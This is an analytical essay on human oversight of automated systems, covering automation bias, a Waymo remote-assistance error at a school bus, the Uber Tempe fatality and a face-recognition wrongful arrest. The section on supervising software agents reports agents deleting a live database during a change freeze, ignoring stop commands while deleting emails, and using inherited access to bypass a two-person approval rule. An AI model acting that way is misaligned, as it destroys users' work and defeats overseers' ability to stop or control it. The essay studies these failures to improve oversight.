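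Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when people follow the machine without consulting the contrary evidence, and strong when they know the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Weak bias resembles complacency, and a designer can respond to it by putting the evidence where the reviewer cannot easily avoid it. That would do little against strong bias, because the reviewer has already seen the evidence and given it too little weight.

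The same clinician may sometimes use AI output to catch a missed finding and sometimes defer to it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had changed a rating after seeing AI output. Sometimes the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than themselves. When their confidence changed but their rating did not, trust in the AI was the main reason. A hospital that routinely asked this question would learn more about which step was failing than it could from the ratings alone.

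### When good advice outweighs bad

The net effect of advice on accuracy depends on how often it is wrong. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, *g* the gain in accuracy over unaided work when it is right, and *l* the loss when it is wrong. Then:

net effect = (1 − e) × g − e × l

The effect is zero when e = g / (g + l), and advice does more harm than good above that rate.

In Skitka's first experiment, the aid handled 88 events correctly and failed on 12. On the 88, students with the aid made 83.03 correct responses and students without it made 71.85, a gain of 12.7 percentage points. On the 12, the published totals imply that students with the aid made 6.18 fewer correct responses, a loss of 51.5 points. The net effect of the aid was therefore 0.88 × 12.7 − 0.12 × 51.5, a gain of about 5 points. The gain and loss would have cancelled out if the aid had been wrong on about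 20 per cent of events. Rainey and colleagues' figures, with a gain of 13.4 and a loss of 4.8, give a break-even rate of 74 per cent.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Net effect with Skitka's figures | Net effect with Rainey and colleagues' figures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +9.5 points | +12.5 points |
| 10% | +6.3 | +11.6 |
| 20% | −0.1 | +9.8 |
| 30% | −6.6 | +7.9 |
| 40% | −13.0 | +6.1 |

The two columns differ because Skitka's students could read the gauges almost perfectly without help, so they had many more correct readings to lose. Dratsch and colleagues' results cannot go into the table because their study had no unaided readings from which to calculate *g* and *l*.

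The calculation assumes that people respond to advice in the same way whatever the error rate, which is unlikely. As an AI improves, its users will probably check it less, so *l* may rise while *e* falls. The calculation also counts all errors equally. If an error caused by bad advice did five times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even rate on Skitka's figures would drop from 20 per cent to under 5 per cent.

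At the error rates of real screening systems, the benefits of AI advice can clearly outweigh any harm from automation bias, as they did in two trials. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez summarises, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support. In a colonoscopy trial, real-time AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40 to 55 per cent.

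These trials are larger and more realistic than any of the experiments with planted errors, so they should carry more weight in deciding whether to use such a tool. They do not refute the eye-tracking result, because a screening programme can find more cancers in total even if its readers have become worse at finding the ones the AI misses. Doctors' performance without AI may also change after they start using it. After four Polish centres introduced AI into colonoscopy, their doctors' detection rate in procedures without it fell from 28 to 22 per cent. The study only compared the periods before and after, so something else may have caused the fall. But if using AI does weaken doctors' skills, a later comparison with unaided doctors would make the AI look more helpful than it was at the start.

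A positive net effect also does not mean that the person is a good safeguard against the AI's errors. Students who had the aid in Skitka's study averaged 88.67 correct out of 100 events, only 0.67 more than they would have scored by obeying it every time. On average, they corrected 5.64 of the aid's 12 errors but got 4.97 of the other 88 events wrong.

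## A remote assistant gives a robotaxi the wrong answer

On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped for a school bus and sent a question about it to a remote assistant. The assistant gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus while students were boarding. This reverses the roles in the clinical experiments, where software gave wrong advice and a person had the chance to reject it.

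*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the main public account. It is a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. According to the report, the westbound bus had stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street at about 7:55 a.m. Its red lights were flashing, and both of its stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side, were extended. The road has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

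The empty Waymo, coming the other way in the left eastbound lane, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. After stopping, the Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the eastbound lane to its right, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove on with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, without a crash.

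Some news reports changed details that matter for finding a cause. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) attributes the Waymo's question to the passing cars, but the NTSB gives no reason for the question. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) puts the Waymo behind the bus, where its cameras would have had a different view.

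### How remote assistance works

A remote assistant advises the car but does not drive it. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the driverless-truck company's assistants to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. A February 2026 letter from Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, to Senator Edward Markey describes a similar arrangement. The car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed, and Waymo's system passes the request to a free assistant with the right certification. The exchange usually takes seconds. The assistant then returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car, and does not watch cars for trouble in the meantime. Requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

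According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. One person could not supervise 43 cars at once but might be able to answer occasional requests for help from them. Whether 70 assistants are enough depends on how often the cars send requests, which Waymo treats as confidential.

Waymo gives the median one-way transmission delay between car and assistant as about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, not counting the time a person takes to look and answer. A delay of that size is unlikely to explain the "No", because the Waymo was standing still, but a picture that had frozen for several seconds could explain it. The transmission delay would matter a great deal to someone steering remotely, because a car at East Oltorf Street's limit of 35 mph travels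 2.3 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.9 metres in 250.

The car's software remains responsible for the driving and, McNamara writes, can use or reject what the assistant sends. In the vast majority of cases, the software resolves the question before anyone answers. If the connection fails, the car is supposed to find a place to pull over.

The car may proceed without an answer, and nobody watches it between questions, so this assistant is neither an approver nor a monitor in Baum and Laux's sense. The assistant still has to go through most of the steps of a review within seconds, usually without having seen what led up to the question. The last step, confirming the effect, may not happen if the assistant goes back to the pool as soon as the car moves off. In that case, nobody at Waymo would be able to notice the mistake while the car was passing the bus.

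### A known form and an unknown cause

The assistant answered "No" when asked about a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The NTSB has not determined why. Applying the guidewords to the assistant's task produces a list of possible causes, but no published evidence establishes any of them.

| Guideword and step | Candidate cause | Record that would help confirm it |
|---|---|---|
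| **EARLY**, gather evidence | The picture was stale and showed the bus before its signals came on | Time stamps on the frames the assistant saw, set against the bus's own cameras |
| **OTHER THAN**, identify | The assistant was looking at a different vehicle | A screen recording that shows which vehicle was in view or highlighted |
| **PART OF**, gather evidence | A passing car, glare or the camera angle hid the lights and stop arms | The same screen recording |
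| **LESS**, gather evidence | The assistant answered after a glance | The time between the picture's arrival and the answer, and the number of requests waiting |
| **AS WELL AS**, gather evidence | The assistant took the passing cars as a sign that the bus was not loading | An interview, and other assistants' answers to the same scene with and without those cars |
| **OTHER THAN**, decide | The assistant misread the prompt, perhaps as asking whether the Waymo had to keep waiting | An interview, and the training material for this prompt |
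| **REVERSE**, act | The assistant meant "Yes" and entered "No" | The input log, any immediate attempt to correct the answer, and the layout of the screen |

The three westbound cars passed between the Waymo and the bus, so each could have briefly hidden the stop arms. The fourth car, which passed shortly before the assistant answered, was on the Waymo's other side and probably did not block the view. The NTSB has not published the timing in seconds, so it is unclear whether any of the first three cars was in the way when the assistant looked.

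Each candidate would also need its own explanation. An assistant might answer after only a glance because the queue is long, or enter the wrong answer because two buttons are close together. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time, and immediately suspends the certification of those who make mistakes until they retrain. Pressure to be quick could contribute to several of the rows. But this assistant's response time is not public, and a slow, careful person looking at a stale picture would have given the same answer.

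The records may well exist. McNamara writes that Waymo logs every interaction between an assistant and a car, and the bus carried several external cameras. In December 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can require recalls, asked Waymo for this kind of material about earlier incidents. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) called for the time of each request to remote assistance, all video of the assistants' involvement, and the criteria by which the car or an assistant decides that the car may pass a stopped bus. It covered incidents up to 3 December, so it does not include the January incident.

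Investigators could settle the first three rows fairly conclusively from the logs. The logs would help less with the others, because misreading the prompt and being swayed by the traffic might leave the same trace. Investigators could show the recorded scene to other assistants under the same conditions. If many of them also answered "No", the display or the wording would be a more likely cause than the individual. The test should be easy to set up, because Waymo already trains assistants on playbacks of real events.

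### What one wrong word can release

The prompt combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "No" is therefore correct both for a delivery van and for a school bus with its lights off, and the car cannot determine from that reply which part the assistant meant to deny. An assistant who could not see the signals might also choose "No" if the screen had no option for "can't tell". The NTSB has not published the list of options. Asking separately about the lights and the stop arms would take slightly longer but make a single misunderstanding easier to detect.

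The two possible wrong answers also have very different costs. A wrong "Yes" keeps the car waiting for perhaps a minute. A wrong "No" can send it past children who are crossing the road. Let *p* be the probability that the signals are active once the answer has arrived, *H* the harm of passing wrongly and *D* the cost of waiting needlessly. Moving is the better choice only if:

p × H < (1 − p) × D, or p < D / (D + H)

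If passing wrongly is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should move only when *p* is below about 0.1 per cent.

A very reliable assistant may not get it that low. Suppose the software puts the probability of active signals at 90 per cent before it asks, and assistants answer this question correctly 99 per cent of the time. After a "No", the probability is:

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%

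That is about 80 times too high. If the software had started at 50 per cent, a "No" would still leave 1 per cent. A second "No" would bring the first case just under the limit, but only if the two assistants' errors were independent. Two people looking at the same blocked view would probably make the same mistake. All these inputs are invented, and Waymo has not published how its cars weigh an answer against their sensors. But the calculation shows that an assistant who is right 99 times in 100 can still be too unreliable for a single answer to release a car.

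McNamara calls the practice of asking the assistant, even when the car could proceed, a "helpful safety redundancy". This is correct if the car moves only when both its software and the assistant allow it to, because the assistant can then only add caution. But if the assistant's "No" can make the car move when its software would have kept it stopped, the assistant adds a new way for the system to fail.

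On the NTSB's account, the second description fits Austin better. The car stood still until the reply came, then moved even though nothing about the bus had changed. But the NTSB doesn't say that the reply caused the car to move. The software usually resolves such questions by itself, and it could have done so here at about the time the reply came. That would be quite a coincidence, and the car's decision log should show whether it happened.

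If nobody had answered, the car would have continued to make its own decisions. Aurora requires that a truck's safety not depend on a reply, and Waymo describes its cars in similar terms. The car could have safely and lawfully stood still until the bus folded in its stop arms. Pulling over, which Waymo says its cars do when they lose their connection, would have meant moving near a bus that was loading. Getting no answer would therefore have been safer than getting the wrong one, unless the software would have stopped waiting.

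The car's ability to reject advice may not help much with this kind of question. In McNamara's example, the car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. The software can check a route against its sensor data. It has less to check an answer about the bus's signals against, because the answer supplies the fact that the software could not determine confidently. The lane past the bus may also have been clear, in which case a collision check would have found no problem with driving on.

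### Markey's criticism and Waymo's account

Senator Edward J. Markey had written to seven companies about remote assistance in February, before the NTSB published its account. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), followed on 31 March. It criticises all seven for refusing to disclose how often assistants intervene, and Waymo for being the only one to employ assistants abroad. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need a local driving licence but not an American one. Average delays at the companies that gave figures ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard limits them.

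All seven companies also claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this claim. It asks whether the assistant held an American licence, whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, and why the car followed the assistant's answer.

The Austin case gives little support to the criticism of overseas staff, because the assistant was in Michigan. A licence would not obviously protect against an outdated picture or a mis-click, though it might help someone who did not know the rule about school buses. Markey's last question is much harder to answer. The report goes slightly further than the NTSB by treating the car as having relied on the wrong information, but that is the most natural reading of the sequence of events.

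Waymo generally defends the programme by saying that assistants give advice and the car does the driving. McNamara adds that assistants retrain every six months and that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, examined the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice. He also reports 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles. If that figure is right, it is a good reason to keep the cars on the road, but it is weak evidence of how well assistants answer questions about school buses, because an illegal pass that hits nobody does not count as a crash. On the Austin incident, World Auto Forum's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* quotes the company only as appreciating the NTSB's work.

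Markey had asked every company to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo declined, citing confidentiality. Without those descriptions or the number of questions assistants answer, nobody outside the company can estimate from one known error how often the assistants are wrong.

The safety researcher Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that we should judge whether the robotaxi and remote assistant together are acceptably safe. This is a better test than asking who was driving. In Austin, the car passed the bus after the assistant gave a wrong answer and the software, which could have rejected it, did not.

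### The software fault and the federal inquiries

Waymo cars had also passed stopped school buses because of a software fault, with no wrong answer from a person. NHTSA opened an evaluation on 17 October 2025 after a news report about an incident in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and past students who were getting off.

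NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of the fault. The cars' software is designed to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, so a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. It installed a correction on every affected car between 5 and 17 November and declared a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed the fix was sufficient and refused to suspend service around schools in Texas.

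Austin ISD, the city's school district, complained that five of the first 19 violations came after Waymo promised, in a letter of 5 November, that the problem was solved, though some of those cars may not yet have received the update. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

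The January incident happened eight weeks after the correction was complete, but it does not by itself show that the correction failed. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus whose lights are flashing or whose stop arm is out. That rule no longer applies if an assistant's wrong answer leads the software to treat the signals as inactive, so a violation could occur even when the correction works as intended. Some of the later violations may have come from the old fault or a new one, not from an assistant's answer.

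On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its earlier evaluation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the remedy, and that the query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused those later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. If its count includes all 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, there must have been at least 13 later incidents. A recall query is not a finding of fault, but it can lead NHTSA to demand a further recall.

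Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Some violations also don't lead to a citation, including the first event that Waymo traced to the software fault.

The NTSB, which can recommend changes but cannot order them, is separately investigating the 12 January incident and similar ones in Austin. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the agency is also looking into a Waymo that passed a bus on 25 March. Both agencies are also investigating a Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, but an assistant became involved there only after the collision.

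When the NTSB opened the Austin investigation in January, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*), which would put it in 2027 or early 2028. Until then, the public will probably not know why the assistant answered "No".

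## A safety driver who intervened too late

A safety driver sits behind the wheel of an experimental automated car, watches it for the whole trip, and takes control if the system fails. She is a monitor in Baum and Laux's sense, because the car keeps going unless she acts. Waymo's assistant in Michigan, by contrast, answered one question and had no duty to watch the car afterwards.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) describes her death as the first involving an autonomous test vehicle. The most detailed account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's logs and on video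 of the safety driver, whom Uber called the operator.

### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph. Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet away and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
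| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, classifies her as an unknown object that is standing still | Still looking down |
| 4.2 | Changes to "vehicle", standing still | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that the "vehicle" will travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes to "bicycle", and soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
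| 1.5 | Changes to "unknown object", now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes to "bicycle", fully in the car's path. Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | The delay ends. Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |
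| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The software tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without recognizing that she was crossing. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people doing so.

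Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but she got no signal when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gently.

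Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90, which either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

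### What the NTSB found about the operator and Uber

The operator looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records show no interaction just before the crash.

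According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. The NTSB also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency contributed to the crash. It called the driver's prolonged distraction a typical effect of such complacency.

That label is debatable. Uber prohibited phone use, so she committed a violation, and she had put the phone in place before the car left the garage. But she had completed this route 73 times in automated mode, and an operator whose car rarely needs help may come to think that watching is unnecessary. Both explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies. Enforcing the phone rule would remove the phone but might not keep a bored operator attentive.

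Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one operator with a tablet so that it could run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this increased the remaining operator's workload and removed a safeguard. A colleague working on a laptop might not have seen Herzberg either, but would probably have deterred the operator from streaming a show instead of watching the road.

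Uber could have discovered the phone use, because a camera in each car filmed the operator. Supervisors rarely watched the video, and usually did so only after somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber kept no record of checks that found nothing, so nobody can calculate how common phone use was. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

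Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a staff messaging program on a work phone while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat. She was not watching the road in either case, but if her lawyers were right, more of the distraction would have come from her job. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years from 28 July 2023. The order left open whether the offence would eventually count as a felony or a misdemeanour.

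### How long can anyone keep watching?

An operator who obeyed the phone rule would probably still have become less vigilant as the shift went on. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reports that people's ability to detect rare events declines mainly in the first 15 minutes of a monitoring task and then levels off. Partly automated driving encourages this decline because it gives the driver little to do. Uber's rules allowed four and a half hours of driving before a compulsory break.

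The size of the decline is uncertain. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had drivers watch for hazards in a simulated automated car. The drivers detected 30 per cent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). *Mind the road*, another simulator study, found no significant overall decline, although responses slowed slightly under automation and stayed stable in manual driving. People may be less careful in a simulator than on a road because missing a simulated hazard hurts nobody.

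### The timing condition

A monitor can prevent harm only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time available

The time available starts at the first sign the person could use and ends at the point of no return, the last moment when acting can still prevent the harm.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator in Tempe would have had two to four seconds to begin braking. The two-second estimate starts from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car came out of a curve and Herzberg was within a driver's normal field of view. The four-second estimate starts from when the software first detected her.

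The NTSB seems to have put the last moment when braking could have prevented the crash at about 2.1 seconds before impact, because the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop. That estimate is cautious, because at full braking the car would have stopped in about 70 feet, and it was then still about 130 feet away. If the brakes had worked at full force instantly, the operator could have waited until about 1.1 seconds before impact. Drivers take a moment to press the pedal fully, so the true limit was probably between 1.1 and 2.1 seconds.

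| First usable sign | Time available by the NTSB's method | Time available with instant full braking |
|---|---|---|
| Software detects Herzberg | 3.5 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Car leaves the curve | 1.9 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Operator looks up | None | None |
| Alert sounds | None | None |

The operator reacted quickly, turning the wheel about one second after looking up. Almost all of the delay came before she noticed the hazard, so training her to react faster would have made little difference. The alert was useless as a first warning, and even one that sounded when the software recognised the emergency would have left about a tenth of a second at best. The design therefore worked only if she noticed the hazard herself.

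### What drivers need in practice

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews research on how long drivers take to resume control when an automated car asks them to. The time is measured from the request to the driver's first deliberate use of the wheel or brake. The average across studies was 2.72 seconds, with individual study means from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Reports from four manufacturers, covering 1,143 takeovers, gave an average of 1.14 seconds.

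A driver who needed 2.72 seconds after the curve would have missed the NTSB's limit at Tempe and only just met the more generous one, while a driver who needed 1.14 seconds would have met both. The shorter time seems closer to what Uber could expect of an attentive operator, because she was supposed to keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, whereas many of the experiments gave drivers a distracting task. But the drivers in the experiments responded to a request, and spotting a person in dark clothes at night may take longer than hearing an alarm. The NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would "likely" have had enough time is about as strong as the evidence supports.

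The average takeover time is a poor basis for design because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest, and some would be many seconds late if a car allowed only the average. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites takeovers in non-critical situations that lasted from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

The two sides of the inequality also affect each other. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. A short takeover time may therefore mean only that the researchers gave drivers little warning. Warning drivers too early can also do harm, because they may take the request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long the particular driver will need in the current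 situation and add a buffer.

Some cars give almost no warning before the driver has to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars whose takeover requests came on average 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before the car left its lane. Both times are shorter than the fastest mean response time in the studies. A driver who is already watching the road may see the problem sooner, but one who relies on the request will usually be too late.

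### Too early, too short and out of order

More time helps a reviewer who would otherwise be late, but it does not by itself correct other timing errors, such as intervening too early, before understanding the situation. For example, a driver startled by an alarm might swerve into an occupied lane when braking would have been enough. An alarm that shows where the hazard is would help her more than a louder one.

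An intervention is too short if the person gives control back while the danger remains. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers on real roads in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of them, the two vehicles came closer to colliding in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Drivers tend to take over when a situation is already deteriorating, so this does not show that taking over made matters worse. But a driver who tapped the brake and switched the automation straight back on could do so just when the danger was greatest. A person who pauses a software agent and then lets it continue with the same permissions makes a similar error.

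An out-of-order intervention consists of the right actions in the wrong sequence. Someone who restores a deleted database before stopping the agent that deleted it may lose the data again. A single emergency control would prevent this by stopping the agent, cancelling its access and only then offering to restore the data. The Tempe operator steered before she braked, but the order made no difference with 0.02 seconds left.

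### When the reviewer supervises a software agent

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. One category, "no timely intervention", covers 60 incidents in which the problem was visible but the user had no real chance to stop the action before it took effect. Another, "intervention or handoff failure", covers 42 in which somebody tried to stop the system or pass control to a person and the attempt failed. Systems that mostly acted on their own accounted for 54 of the 60 and 17 of the 42. An incident can belong to several categories, and public reports are not a representative sample, so these counts cannot show how common each failure is.

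In one incident of the first kind, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. That is longer than most takeover times, but a driver can brake without reading anything first. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers needed a median of 16 seconds for even the plainest prompt. Even a user who was watching would probably still have been reading when the deletion finished.

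In an incident of the second kind, a director of alignment research at Meta saw an agent begin to delete emails from her inbox in bulk. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the agent kept going. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program there, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. She noticed the problem and decided what to do while most of the harm was still preventable, so a faster alert would have been less useful than a working stop button.

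The user had even less chance to intervene in the Replit case of July 2025. Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database during an explicit freeze on changes. The founder's first usable sign came after the deletion was complete, so the time available to intervene was less than zero. Wang and colleagues use the case as an example of insufficient control, because the agent ignored a restriction the founder had already set. A review workflow can also leave no time to intervene if an alert waits in a queue, as it does for half an hour in Carlucci and colleagues' scenario.

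### When nobody could be quick enough

If an attentive driver could act in time, it makes sense to help drivers stay attentive and notice hazards sooner. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. The camera is better than no check, but it cannot detect whether a driver facing the road is paying attention. Railways have had a similar problem with pedals that drivers must press to show they are awake. According to *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026), drivers can learn to respond automatically even when they are less aware of the situation.

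People who supervise software agents may also become less attentive between failures. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), several participants said they checked later tasks more carefully after learning of a failure, but the effect seemed short-lived. Occasional planted errors might therefore help for a while, provided supervisors have enough time to act on what they find.

None of these measures can work when there is too little time for any human to respond. One remedy is to let a machine act instead. In Volvo's simulation, automatic braking started 1.4 seconds before impact and usually prevented the collision, partly because the slower car gave Herzberg time to walk clear. The drawback is false alarms, which were Uber's reason for the delay. Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

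The lower speed also helps by giving the driver more time to respond. If the brakes engage fully at once, a driver who sees someone 243 feet ahead has under three seconds to respond at 44 mph and about six at 25 mph. Similarly, a waiting period before a software agent's deletion takes effect would give the person overseeing it more time to intervene.

A third remedy is to make the harmful action impossible. The agent that needed nine seconds used an access token that was meant for managing web domains but also allowed it to delete the live database. Without that permission, the agent could not have deleted the database, however fast it acted. The restriction has to be in the permissions, because an instruction such as the founder's freeze works only if the agent follows it.

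Requiring approval before each dangerous action removes the deadline, but people may then approve carelessly, as they did in the permission-prompt experiments. An agent may also bypass the approval step. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, which let it bypass the rule that two people must sign off changes to live systems. It then deleted and rebuilt part of a cloud service, and the service was offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Such a rule protects the system only if the agent cannot use a person's exemption from it.

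## Confirming the wrong person in a face recognition search

Unlike the safety driver in Tempe, who had a few seconds to prevent a death, Detroit police had ten months to correct a wrong face recognition match before they arrested the man it pointed to. Several people looked at the match in that time, and none of them corrected it.

A police search usually starts with a still from security footage, called the probe image. Software compares the face in it with every face in a database, which may contain driving licence photos as well as mugshots, and returns a ranked list of the most similar ones. An analyst reviews the list and either picks one person as an investigative lead or reports that there is none. If the analyst picks someone, an investigator then looks for evidence that this person committed the crime. The list only ranks resemblance, so someone can be ranked first even when the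 culprit's photo is not in the database.

### From a blurred still to an arrest

In October 2018, a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Police later arrested Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft. The fullest account is the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning group, filed on his behalf. It gives only Williams's side, and the city settled without admitting liability, but sworn testimony from the state police supports much of the complaint's account of the search.

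The shop's camera had filmed the thief from above, with a baseball cap shading his face. In March 2019, Detroit police sent three stills to the Michigan State Police. The analyst who took the request describes her work in the ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023). She cropped one still and ran it through two algorithms, each of which returned 243 faces. Williams was ninth on one list and did not appear on the other. A search of FBI photos returned nothing.

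His absence from the second list was weaker evidence than it might seem. In the ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of Krystal Howard* (2023), a manager in the same unit called that algorithm "antiquated" and believed that the state had not paid for an update since 2001. The photo in ninth place came from an expired licence, which should have caused more doubt. The state also held a newer photo of Williams, but according to the complaint it did not come up as a likely match. The analyst testified that she had not checked whether the licence was current. No protocol required her to compare the probe image with other photos of the same person.

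She compared the two faces feature by feature, decided that they were similar enough, and emailed her report to a senior colleague for peer review. The colleague agreed, but had received only the report on Williams, without the other 485 faces on the lists. The manager testified that reviewers could open the original search and did so about half the time.

The report sent to Detroit carried a warning in capital letters that it was neither a positive identification nor probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

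| Date | Step | What the person relied on |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2019 | A security contractor picks Williams from six photos | The shop's video. She had not been in the shop, already knew about the match and held a still from the video while she chose |
| 30 July | A detective writes a warrant request | The match, which he called a "hit", and the contractor's choice. He did not mention that she was not a witness |
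| By 31 July | A supervisor signs the request | The detective's request. The supervisor worked in timekeeping and had no experience of investigations |
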